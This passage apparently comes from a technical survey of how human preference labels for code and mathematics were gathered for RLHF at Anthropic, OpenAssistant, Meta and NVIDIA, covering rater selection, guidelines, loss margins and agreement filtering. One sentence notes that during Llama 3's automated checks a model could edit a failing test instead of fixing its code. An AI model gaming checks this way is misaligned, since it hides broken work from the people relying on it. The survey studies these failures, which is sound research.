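Dubois and colleagues also recruited on MTurk, but they tested candidates' labels against their own. Candidates compared 25 pairs of answers on which most of the five student authors had agreed. The researchers kept 16 of the 34 candidates, each of whom had matched the authors more than 70% of the time. Choosing pairs with a clear majority made the test fairer, but it probably also left out the hardest comparisons. The researchers later dismissed one rater who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

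The guideline listed accuracy as one of several considerations and gave the example of a reply that names the wrong US president. It made the rater's own preference the final test. It didn't mention research or skipping, and it had no option for a tie. If the difference between two answers was unclear, the rater could mark one as "slightly better" but was supposed to do so as rarely as possible. About 18% of the choices were marked this way, and the researchers gave them the same weight as the others in training. A rater's guess between two programs could therefore become an ordinary label instead of being discarded.

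The pay indicates how much time raters had for each comparison. The guideline rate was $0.25 per pair, based on an estimate that a comparison would usually take no more than a minute, which works out at $15 an hour. Raters earned a median of $21 an hour, which means 84 comparisons an hour, or about 43 seconds each. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, about the length of the commented function for finding the largest number. Most people would need around 25 seconds to read a pair of that length, leaving little time to think of a revealing input, let alone run both programs.

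These raters also chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and answers containing lists 69% of the time. Longer answers may often have been better, so this doesn't prove they judged wrongly. But models trained on the feedback also produced longer answers, and the researchers list the preference for length among their raters' possible biases. Such a bias would favour a commented program over a terse one, even if the rater hadn't considered whether either worked.

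#### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote the prompts and nearly all the replies themselves, then rated and ranked one another's work. The guidelines gave accuracy more weight than the other two sets did. They told volunteers not to rank replies by length, and to place a reply that admits ignorance below a correct one but above an incorrect one. Anthropic's reward model had made its worst mistakes on comparisons of that kind. A volunteer who spotted the bug in the commented function would have had to rank the function last, below a reply of "I don't know".

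The advice for unfamiliar subjects was less consistent. Volunteers rating a single reply were supposed to research its accuracy and skip the task if they couldn't establish whether it was valid. The instructions for ranking, which supplied the data for the reward model, didn't repeat this, though a careful volunteer might have followed the same rule for both tasks. The ranking page also had an option to mark all the answers as factually incorrect, which volunteers could use if every program was broken. The only advice specific to code was that people writing replies should name the programming language so that the website could colour the text correctly.

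Volunteers earned points and places on a leaderboard instead of money. Kilcher and colleagues gave more points for tasks that took more effort, though the points still rewarded people for completing tasks. Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the researchers combined their rankings by a voting method that gives priority to the strongest majorities. This reduces the effect of one volunteer missing a bug, provided that most of the others notice it. Many contributors came from the open-source machine-learning community, so they may have known more about programming than a typical crowd, but the researchers didn't test their knowledge of it.

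On HumanEval, OpenAssistant's 30-billion-parameter model solved 20% of the problems after training on the written replies, and a version with RLHF solved 15%. The difference is about eight of the 164 problems, which could be due to chance. Kilcher and colleagues also trained their reward models on rankings of replies written by people, whereas OpenAI used rankings of its own models' outputs. They suspect this is partly why RLHF improved their models less consistently than OpenAI's. The lower score is therefore only weak evidence that volunteers misjudged code.

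## Meta's guidelines for Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 language models from raters hired through outside vendors. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2* how Meta selected these raters and what it asked of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the changes for Llama 3, for which Meta relied heavily on automatic checks for code and mathematics.

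### Comparing two replies

Raters for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, wrote a prompt and received two replies from different variants of the model, with different settings for randomness. They had to choose one reply and mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta chose this two-reply format over others mainly because it allowed the widest variety of prompts.

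As at Anthropic, raters who had never programmed could avoid code by asking about something else. But Meta did steer them, asking for fairly simple prompts at first and then for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Touvron and colleagues don't list these skills or break down the 1,418,091 comparisons by subject, so the amount of code is unknown.

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, so its raters, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to weigh one against the other. Helpfulness meant how well a reply fulfilled the user's request and provided the information they wanted. A helpful reply could still be unsafe, such as one giving instructions for making a bomb.

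The definition of helpfulness doesn't mention truth or accuracy. As with OpenAI's guidelines, a bug that the rater noticed would count against a reply, but the definition doesn't require raters to look for bugs. The full guidelines may have required it. Touvron and colleagues refer to "provided criteria" for the choice. They outline the safety criteria in some detail, but for helpfulness they publish only the short definition.

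Meta also trained its reward models on public datasets. The largest contained just over a million comparisons from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Some of what the helpfulness model learned about code may therefore have come from people who never saw Meta's guidelines.

### Strong and weak preferences

The helpfulness reward model agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs in which they had marked one reply as significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure. Touvron and colleagues attribute the difference to raters' subjectivity and the small details that distinguish similar replies. They consider accuracy on clearly different replies most important for improving the model. This priority makes sense for two drafts of a letter but may not for code, since two programs can look nearly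 identical when only one of them works.

Meta also used the degree of preference in training. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap, so that the penalty for each comparison became

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In the larger of the two versions Meta tested, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better" and 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker degrees. Suppose a rater overlooks that the commented function from earlier fails on negative numbers, and marks it as significantly better than the correct one. The slope of the penalty determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. If the reward model starts by giving both functions the same score, the slope is 0.95 in size with the margin and 0.50 without it, so the rater's confidence almost doubles the initial effect of the mistake.

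In a test, the margin raised the reward model's accuracy on the strongest preferences from 79.1% to 80.7%, but its average accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

Meta appears to have kept comparisons labeled "negligibly better/unsure" in the training data, since it gave them a margin of zero, whereas OpenAI dropped ties and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences. If so, raters' guesses counted as preferences, as in AlpacaFarm. These labels became much more common as the models improved, because raters increasingly had to choose between two good replies.

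### Guidelines for writing answers

Some of Meta's annotators wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The guidelines required these answers to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and gave harmlessness priority when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. Nothing in the paper indicates that the same criteria applied when annotators compared answers.

Reviewers then checked the annotations and were to approve those that fitted the conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no grammatical, spelling or other writing errors, and avoided criminal, dangerous, abusive or sexually explicit content. Truthfulness wasn't a separate criterion at this stage, so a reviewer could have approved a well-written program with a bug.

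Meta stopped collecting human-written examples for Llama 2 after 27,540. Its researchers examined 180 of them and found that the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so they shifted more of the effort to having people compare answers. Touvron and colleagues argue that people can usefully judge answers they couldn't have written, just as people who aren't accomplished artists can appreciate and criticise art.

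The analogy suits poems better than programs, because whether a program works doesn't depend on whether a reader enjoys it. The argument can still hold for code if raters can test it, because running a function on a few lists takes less skill than writing the function.

### Four tests for raters

Candidates had to pass a series of tests, which Touvron and colleagues describe in an appendix:

| Test | Content | Duration | Pass mark |
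|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | 50 minutes in total, with each part timed | 90% on the first part to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two answers to write | Not given | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking several answers to the same prompt | Not given | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 questions |
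| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Not given | An average score above 4 |

The pass marks for agreement were stricter than the soft 75% cutoffs OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the third test, candidates had to match the team on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%.

None of the tests is described as covering code or mathematics. Some questions may have involved one or the other, but candidates could choose which prompts to answer in the fourth test, so they could have avoided a few technical ones. The third test, like OpenAI's ranking exercise, could penalise a candidate for noticing a bug that Meta's team had missed.

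The tests suited general conversation better than code, as did Anthropic's selection of raters by how they wrote. Good reading comprehension might still help a rater notice that a program ignores part of a request.

### Human evaluations with and without code

For its final evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, Meta asked raters which of two models' replies was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". Three raters judged each pair on a seven-point scale, and the evaluation used more than 4,000 prompts. The published definition of helpfulness for the training comparisons did not explicitly include honesty. OpenAI had likewise put truthfulness first only in evaluation.

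The largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, which leaves 32.5% for ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues describe the two models as on par in these evaluations, but they list the absence of coding and reasoning prompts as a limitation. However, one of their example prompts is labelled as reasoning, and requires the model to work out how many of 60 jelly beans remain after someone removes 35%, then explain the answer. A few such prompts would have made little difference to the overall result.

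The omission matters because the models differed greatly in programming ability. Before its training as a chat model, the largest Llama 2 solved 29.9% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the version of ChatGPT that Meta tested. An evaluation with many programming prompts might well have favoured ChatGPT, if raters could tell which programs worked. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, where Llama 2 scored 56.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%.

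Meta measured agreement among the evaluation's raters with a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for helpfulness, depending on the models compared, and from 0.70 to 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues note that raters tend to agree less on subjective questions. The prompts contained no code, so Meta could not test whether raters would have agreed more about programs.

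Raters also preferred Llama 2-Chat for its style on some factual questions that both models answered correctly. The researchers therefore caution that its advantage on factual questions doesn't indicate how often either model invents facts.

For Llama 3, Meta created a human evaluation set with 1,800 prompts in twelve categories, including coding and reasoning. It withheld the prompts from its own modelling teams so that they couldn't accidentally tune the model to them. Its published results combine all the categories, so they don't show which model raters preferred for code.

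### What changed with Llama 3

Meta describes the comparison process for Llama 3 as similar to that for Llama 2. Raters again held conversations with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. They still had four degrees of preference to choose from, but the lowest was now "marginally better", without the word "unsure". Meta trained only on choices marked better or significantly better. It also removed the margin term from the training loss, because the term helped less as the amount of data grew.

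Discarding weak preferences removes many guesses, but it can also remove correct judgments. Suppose a rater compares two functions, one with comments and one without. The rater notices that the commented function fails on negative numbers, considers this a minor fault, and marks the other function as slightly better. Meta would discard this comparison but keep one from a rater who missed the bug and confidently chose the commented function.

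Meta also encouraged raters to improve the reply they had chosen, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. It then ranked the edited reply first, the chosen reply second and the rejected reply last. As with Anthropic's edited replies, a rater who corrects a bug creates a pair of programs that differ only in that bug. But a rater who misses the bug may choose the broken program over a working one and improve only its comments, which places two broken versions above the working program.

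Meta trained a reward model on these labels, used it to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and then trained Llama 3 to imitate that answer. Meta also trained Llama 3 directly on the most recent comparisons, using Direct Preference Optimization.

The paper on Llama 3 gives the share of comparisons in each category, which the earlier paper didn't. It also gives the make-up of the example answers that the model learned to imitate, most of them written by models:

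| Category | Share of comparisons | Share of example answers |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 52.66% |
| Coding | 6.93% | 14.89% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 21.19% |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 3.01% |
| Exam-like questions | Not listed | 8.14% |
| Long documents | Not listed | 0.11% |

Coding made up about one in fourteen of the Llama 3 comparisons. Mathematics has no category of its own, so its share is unknown. Coding and "reasoning and tools" each made up a much larger share of the example answers than of the comparisons, and for reasoning and tools the share was more than three times as large. The paper doesn't give the total number of comparisons, but if it was the same as for Llama 2, about 98,000 of them concerned code.

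### Specialist models and unspecified raters

Meta reports using a "code expert" to collect high-quality human annotations for code. The expert is a language model that Meta had trained further on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. The paper doesn't explain how the expert was used in annotation, but the model probably wrote answers for raters to judge. Better answers can be harder to judge because the remaining mistakes are less obvious.

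*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not describe any programming qualifications for the people who compared code, though Meta may have employed programmers without mentioning it. For its multilingual data, Meta does report that linguists and native speakers supplied the human-written examples. Meta comes closest to discussing raters' knowledge of code when it explains why it used model-generated examples, which it describes as cheaper, easier to produce in quantity, and "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". This suggests that Meta saw expertise as a limit on what human annotation could achieve, at least at a reasonable cost.

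### Automatic checks on code and mathematics

Meta ran code on a large scale to filter example answers for the model to imitate. For about a million programming conversations, Llama 3 wrote a solution and a set of tests. Software checked the solution for errors such as invalid syntax, then ran the tests. If anything failed, the model revised its work, and Meta kept only conversations that passed every check. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision.

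These checks could still miss the bug in the commented function. A model that fails to handle negative numbers in the function may also fail to test for them. After a failed test, the model could also change the test instead of the code. Meta acknowledges that the procedure only approximates correctness.

Code in answers to rater-written prompts was harder to run. The answers often mixed code with explanation, and some users asked for pseudocode or a change to a few lines, neither of which can run on its own. Meta instead had earlier versions of Llama 3 judge whether the code was correct and well styled, and kept only answers that passed both tests. This initially lowered benchmark scores because it removed too many answers to difficult prompts, so Meta revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Raters would also have had difficulty running code fragments, even with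 an execution environment.

Meta also used system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model, to make code in the example answers more readable and better documented. In the sample Meta published, the program written with these instructions uses less memory. It also has more comments and clearer variable names, the same features that make the broken function look trustworthy.

For mathematics, Llama 3 generated several step-by-step solutions to each problem, and Meta kept those that reached the correct answer. This would remove the incomplete solution of x² = 5x, but not the faulty simplification of 16/64. To catch such faulty reasoning, Meta trained further models to judge individual steps. Some solutions combined reasoning with Python code, and Meta ran the code to help eliminate invalid ones.

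People contributed to this work mostly by writing problems. Meta drew up a classification of mathematical skills and asked people for questions on skills where the model was weak. Meta had correct answers to use as a filter, but the paper does not indicate that raters saw them when comparing solutions.

### Time and means of checking

Meta does not disclose in either paper how long raters could take over a comparison, how long they spent, how much time it paid for, or what rates it paid. The only time limits it mentions are in the first admission test.

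The final weekly batch for Llama 2 contained 249,356 comparisons. At five minutes each, this would have taken about 520 people working 40 hours a week, and at ten minutes about 1,040. Meta doesn't report the average time per comparison, or the number of raters, which would allow a rough estimate of it. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth of the batches partly to new raters and partly to raters becoming more efficient with experience. That efficiency could mean that raters spotted faults faster or that they checked less.

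Replies in the Llama 3 coding comparisons averaged 463 tokens, the equivalent of about 350 words of ordinary prose. A rater would need around three minutes just to read a pair at normal speed, and code usually takes longer.

Neither paper mentions an execution environment or reference solutions for ordinary comparisons of code or mathematics. Neither includes guidance on checking a program, whereas *HelpSteer3-Preference* at least describes what its raters should look for in code. Meta's raters may have run programs on their own computers.

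Raters came closest to having a documented way to check the model's work when they judged Llama 3's use of tools. The model could run Python code, search the web, or query Wolfram Alpha, a service that solves mathematical problems. For each message, raters compared two versions from the model, or edited one if both had major problems. They couldn't rank or edit the tools' output, but it became part of the conversation, so they could see what the model's code had produced on the input the model had chosen. A rater who suspected a bug could presumably ask the model to run the code again on other input, such as a list of negative numbers, but only after choosing a message to continue the conversation.

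## NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 and its specialist raters for code and science

NVIDIA published far more about its raters than Meta did. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, its 2025 dataset, comes with about eight pages of rater guidelines, a list of the countries raters worked in, and an analysis of the reasons they gave for their choices. It is the fullest public record of rater guidelines for code and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

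The dataset has four parts, each with its own requirement for raters:

| Part | Comparisons | Share | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | No specific expertise |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | Work experience in software engineering |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | Fluency in the language |
| STEM | 4,918 | 12.2% | A degree in a relevant subject |
| Total | 40,476 | 100% | |

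The code prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share before April 2023. Python accounts for 38.2% of them, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS together for another 23.3%. The STEM prompts come from WildChat, a larger collection that runs to April 2024. NVIDIA doesn't break the STEM part down by subject, so the amount of mathematics is unknown. Seventeen models that were popular in August 2024 wrote the answers. The bugs in their code were probably easier to find than those in code from current models.

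### Who judged the code

NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2, had almost no code because its roughly 1,000 raters, all in the United States, "lacked expertise in the coding domain" (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). NVIDIA used a simple filter to remove prompts containing snippets of popular programming languages, and told raters to skip any remaining task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. OpenAI, by contrast, had let InstructGPT's raters decide for themselves whether they knew enough.

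For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA kept this rule for every pool except the code raters. General, STEM and multilingual raters had to skip tasks that involved code, such as writing a Python function to compute Fibonacci numbers or checking whether some C++ code has a bug. They also had to skip a task if only one of the two answers contained non-trivial code. They could still judge questions about computing that needed no code, such as how Python differs from C++. STEM raters were therefore supposed to skip code even when it concerned their own field, such as a physics simulation.

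*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper about written feedback on model answers, describes the entry requirement a little more loosely, as relevant qualifications such as an undergraduate degree in a related field or software engineering experience. *HelpSteer3-Preference* doesn't give a minimum number of years of experience or indicate whether the vendor, Scale AI, matched raters to the dataset's fourteen programming languages. A web developer may never have used Rust, for example, and the printed list of reasons for skipping a task doesn't include an unfamiliar programming language. Raters may have been able to skip such tasks anyway, since *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some raters on that earlier project skipped tasks they couldn't judge effectively.

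The code raters worked in different places from the others:

| Location | Code | STEM | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.3% | 58.9% | 57.3% |
| India | 19.9% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Egypt | 15.4% | None | Under 0.05% |
| Canada | 6.8% | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| Palestinian territories | 4.7% | None | None |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 17.0% | 16.9% |

Scale AI considered regional living costs and the skills a project required when it set raters' pay. NVIDIA doesn't publish the pay rates.

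### Five ratings and a ranking

Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. They wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. Then they chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as too bad to compare.

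On the correctness scale, a 5 means the answer is completely accurate and leaves out nothing necessary. A 4 allows a small omission but nothing misleading, a 3 is a mixture of correct and incorrect information, a 2 is mostly wrong or incomplete, and a 1 is wrong throughout. Raters can also tick five checkboxes for more specific faults: incorrect information, missing key information, a missed requirement, an unwarranted refusal, and information that was out of date by July 2024. A rater who notices that the solution of x² = 5x omits x = 0 can tick the box for missing key information.

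HelpSteer2's raters could tick another box if they were unsure about correctness because they couldn't verify key information. The printed HelpSteer3 guidelines don't include this box, so a software engineer who couldn't work out whether a program ran correctly still had to give it a score.

When raters chose between the answers, NVIDIA told them to apply the criteria in this order:

1. Overall helpfulness
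2. Correctness and completeness, with following instructions ahead of factual accuracy
3. Coherence and clarity
4. Length, normally only to break a tie
5. Complexity of language, again normally only to break a tie

Correctness is the second criterion, but it also affects the first, helpfulness, which NVIDIA defines as an overall score that takes all the other ratings into account. The guidelines don't specify how much an error should lower that score, so raters decide. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with length. Those raters were evidently reluctant to call an answer helpful if they thought it was wrong. However, their prompts included almost no code, and the correctness scores reflect what raters believed to be correct.

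NVIDIA also told raters to weigh errors by their impact instead of counting them. Its example is a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The other gets the date and city right but names England. The first is better despite having twice as many errors, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

### Applying the order to the two functions

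Suppose a code rater compares the two functions for finding the largest number in a list and notices that A, the commented one, returns 0 when every number is negative. Under a strict reading, A's misleading description rules out a 4 for correctness, so a 3 seems right. B, the terse function, gets a 5.

Under the rule about impact, the rater must now consider how the function will be used. The bug will never appear with a list of exam marks, but with winter temperatures it could produce a wrong answer on the first day. A rater who considers the bug serious might give A a 3 for helpfulness and B a 5, and mark B as much better, as the guidelines require when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A rater who considers it minor, and dislikes B's lack of comments, might give both a 4. Correctness then breaks the tie, and B is rated slightly better. A can win only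 if the rater values its comments more than a correct result.

A rater who misses the bug will probably prefer A. Under the guidelines, when two correct answers differ significantly in clarity, raters should mark the clearer one as "better", the middle of the three degrees of preference. A rater who follows every instruction but doesn't test a negative list will therefore record a fairly strong preference for the broken program.

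### Comments, coding style and ways of checking

NVIDIA asked code raters to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles, for which it cites Google's published style guides. Both instructions favour A. *HelpSteer3-Preference* mentions them in its account of data collection, but the printed guidelines don't include them, so it's unclear where they ranked among the criteria. Comments would fit most naturally under clarity, which comes third, but a rater could also count them directly towards helpfulness.

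Raters could use a search engine to check facts against freely available sources. NVIDIA prohibited them from using language models, and both of its vendors took unspecified measures to enforce this. A search can show whether a library has the function that an answer calls, or whether a later version removed an option, but it won't show that a loop starts from the wrong value.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* contains no instruction to run code or write tests, and no mention of an execution environment, reference solutions or a time limit. Engineers may well have run some of the programs anyway. Wang and colleagues come closest to describing this in the companion paper, where they explain why written feedback on code was longer than average (519 characters against 438). They write that coding prompts often required raters to check the implementation, which often used real software libraries, and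 that this gave raters concrete problems to point out. They don't say whether raters checked the code by reading it, running it or looking up documentation.

NVIDIA excluded prompts that called for answers of more than 2,000 words, because these would have required more effort than its contracts with the vendors covered. In code tasks, the conversation leading up to the answers averaged 3,343 characters and each of the two answers averaged 2,101, so a rater had about 7,500 characters to read. That would take more than five minutes at the speed of reading ordinary prose. The rater also had to write at least 110 words of justification, and any tests took additional time.

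Requiring written justifications may have improved the labels, because someone who has to defend a helpfulness score in 50 words needs to look at the code long enough to find something to mention. But comments and variable names are the easiest things to mention, and NVIDIA had specifically asked about comments.

### Reasons raters gave for their choices

NVIDIA searched the short explanations of raters' choices for words associated with different qualities:

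| Quality | General | STEM | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 49.4% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
| Coherence | 50.0% | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| Length and detail | 31.3% | 33.5% | 38.0% |
| Helpfulness | 17.2% | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| Complexity | 8.6% | 10.7% | 12.5% |

An explanation can count towards several rows. STEM raters used words about correctness most often, which the researchers attribute to facts mattering more in those subjects than in, for example, requests for a story. Code raters used more words about length than the other two groups, which the researchers think is probably due to the instruction about comments.

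Keyword counts are a crude measure of what raters cared about. NVIDIA took the keywords from the 500 most frequent words in raters' explanations, and acknowledges that the method misses many relevant explanations. The reliability of the matches it does find is also doubtful for code, although NVIDIA considers them reliable. The correctness list includes "missing" and "understand" but not "bug", "crash", "works" or "fails". An engineer who complained that a program "is missing comments" or praised one for being "easy to understand" would count as having mentioned correctness. If a rater described a bug by writing that function A "returns 0 for a list of negative numbers", the explanation would count towards coherence instead of correctness, because "list" is one of the words for formatting.

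Longer explanations also have more chances to contain a keyword. Code explanations averaged 247 characters and general ones 228, which could account for part of the difference in how often they contained one. In HelpSteer2-Preference, where explanations were about twice as long, 67.7% contained a correctness word, although the dataset had almost no code. A rater can also call a program correct without having checked it.

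In the code part, the chosen answers were 19.4% longer on average than the rejected ones, compared with 10.6% for STEM and 8.7% for general prompts. Longer programs can be better. When a separate group of annotators edited code answers for the companion dataset, the answers grew by an average of 782 characters, while edited STEM answers became slightly shorter. Wang and colleagues think the editors were adding comments and explanations, or handling cases the original answers didn't cover, such as making a program work on Windows as well as Unix.

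### Agreement after filtering

NVIDIA reports very high agreement among its code raters. Their agreement was 0.897 out of a possible 1 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences much more heavily than small ones and, like Meta's statistic, corrects for chance. Agreement was almost the same for STEM (0.894) and general prompts (0.896).

NVIDIA calculated its agreement figures after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people rated each pair, and NVIDIA kept only the three labels that were most alike. If these still differed by more than 2 points on the scale from −3 to 3, it dropped the pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* doesn't give the agreement before filtering, but the paper on the previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, shows how much this procedure can change the figure. Wang and colleagues started with a kappa of 0.489. Removing outlying labels and pairs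 with large disagreements raised it to 0.843, and removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

Some of this increase is automatic, because selecting the most similar labels makes raters look more consistent than they were. Even if five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would choose the same one. NVIDIA also compared degrees of preference, so three people who chose the same answer this way wouldn't always have passed its filter.

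The filter can also discard the only correct rating. Suppose five engineers compare the two functions. Four miss the bug and mark A as better, a score of −2 each. The fifth tests a list of negative numbers and marks B as much better, a score of 3. NVIDIA would keep three of the −2s, discard the 3 as an outlier, and record perfect agreement on the wrong answer. If only three engineers had rated the pair and one had found the bug, NVIDIA would have dropped the pair because the scores were too far apart.

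Wang and colleagues justify the practice by their inspection of early feedback for the companion dataset, where they found that outliers tended to be mistaken. Their example is a rater who considers an answer slightly helpful when four others consider it perfect. The outlier is probably mistaken on most prompts, but the labels would look the same if one rater out of five had found a well-hidden bug.

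A majority vote among several raters can be more or less reliable than a single rater, depending on how easy the bug is to find. If each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of catching it, a majority will catch it 84% of the time, but if each has a 30% chance, a majority will catch it only 16% of the time, less often than a single rater would. Because high agreement is possible in both cases, a kappa of 0.897 doesn't show that the labels are accurate.

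Other researchers could test the programs in the dataset, since it is public. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page, it includes up to three individual preferences for each pair, with the raters' reasons, so the discarded labels are probably not available.

### Reward models trained on each part

NVIDIA trained separate reward models on different parts of the dataset, all starting from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It used a variant of the usual penalty that multiplies each comparison by its degree of preference, m:

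−m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where m is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. As with Meta's margin, a confident mistake counts for more. Suppose the correct program wins 60% of comparisons of some kind, but only slightly, while a polished wrong one wins the other 40% and is marked as better. The weights are 0.6 × 1 and 0.4 × 2, so the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. The reward model would favour the wrong program although most of the labels favoured the correct one.

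NVIDIA tested the reward models on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer. In the easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or better formatted, and in the hard ones, the incorrect answer is. The last two columns below cover all of RM-Bench's subjects, including ordinary conversation and safety. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the reward model scored the correct answer higher.

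| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 71.4 | 65.5 | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| STEM only | 79.9 | 68.5 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| General only | 79.8 | 63.1 | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 66.8 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| General, STEM and Code | 84.5 | 69.3 | 92.1 | 71.1 |

The reward model trained on software engineers' labels was worse at recognising correct code than the models trained on STEM or multilingual labels, even though the STEM and multilingual raters had to skip non-trivial code. It scored higher than the other models when the correct answer was also the more polished one, but barely better than chance when the incorrect answer was more polished, as in the comparison between functions A and B.

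A second test, JudgeBench, gave a similar result for code. The model trained on code labels scored 54.8%, and the one trained on STEM labels scored 66.7%. But the published coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests that JudgeBench has only 42 coding comparisons, so the gap would be five comparisons. In mathematics, the model trained on code labels scored higher, with 83.9% against 75.0%.

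NVIDIA says the code scores are poor because both tests measure only whether a program is correct, whereas its raters also considered comments and style, as instructed. Correct programs in RM-Bench often have no comments. The researchers therefore suggest combining their code labels with datasets that focus on correctness.

This is plausible, but missed bugs would produce the same pattern in the scores as a real preference for comments and style. The parts also differ in other ways, such as the code prompts coming from an older collection than the STEM and general ones. Differences of two or three points between single training runs may not mean much.

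The STEM labels seem to have been more useful than the code labels. When NVIDIA left the STEM part out of the full dataset, the mathematics score fell from 82.7% to 75.8%. Leaving out the code part hardly changed the mathematics score and raised the code score from 66.1% to 68.4%.

The preference for longer answers became much stronger when NVIDIA used a reward model to train a language model. In the labels, chosen answers were only 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones. Training with the reward model from the last row of the table increased the average length of the language model's answers to one set of test prompts from 3,790 characters to 13,133.

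### Two judges trained on the same labels

NVIDIA also trained generative reward models, which write an analysis of the answers before scoring them. It trained two of them on all the HelpSteer3 labels, one starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the other from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1. NVIDIA had derived the 49B model from the 70B model and then trained it further on reasoning tasks.

The training rewarded both judges for matching the raters. The penalty for each pair of answers was the sum of the judge's errors in predicting the two helpfulness scores and the ranking, which ran from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Suppose the raters missed the bug in function A, gave A a 5 and B a 4, and marked A as better, with a ranking of 2. A judge that finds the bug might give A a 3 and B a 5, with a ranking of 5. Its penalty is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, while a judge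 that misses the bug and gives the same scores and ranking as the raters has a penalty of 0.

Even so, the judge that started from the reasoning model became good at recognising correct answers. The table also includes a third judge, which started from the same reasoning model but learned only from the HelpSteer2-Preference labels:

| Starting model | Labels | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code |
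|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | HelpSteer3 | 91.4 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | HelpSteer3 | 70.8 | 61.0 |
| Reasoning model | HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.2 | 73.9 |

Changing the starting model made a difference of 20.6 percentage points in mathematics and 14 in code, compared with 0.2 and 1.1 for changing the labels. HelpSteer2's raters had no expertise in code and saw hardly any, yet their labels were nearly as useful for training a judge of code as those in a collection that included 8,857 comparisons by software engineers. Most of the ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones must therefore have come from the starting model. The labels may mainly have taught it to express as a score what it could already work out.

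The comparison doesn't show how much the labels added, because NVIDIA's published results don't include either starting model's score before this training. The Llama judge's low scores were also partly due to the method. NVIDIA found that a generative judge needs a starting model that reasons before it answers. A conventional reward model trained from the same Llama model on the same labels scored 82.7% for mathematics and 66.1% for code, which reduces the reasoning model's advantage to about nine points in each.

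## Collections that gave raters reference answers or running code

NVIDIA hired software engineers for its code comparisons and let them search the web, but its published guidelines included no instruction to run the programs. A few other projects made checking part of the task. Some gave raters a worked solution to a mathematical problem or asked them to judge each line of an answer, and others showed people what a program did before they voted on it.

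### Step labels for mathematics

A step label records whether one line of a solution is right. The rater reads a single solution from the top and marks where it goes wrong, rather than choosing between two whole answers. Developers use these labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which estimates after each step the probability that the solution is still correct. They train an outcome reward model only on whether the final answer was right, which software can check against a known answer.

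*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind, using the school word problems in GSM8K. Raters saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that stated something incorrect, or that had to be undone for the solution to succeed. The researchers then labelled every earlier step correct, and the marked step and everything after it incorrect.

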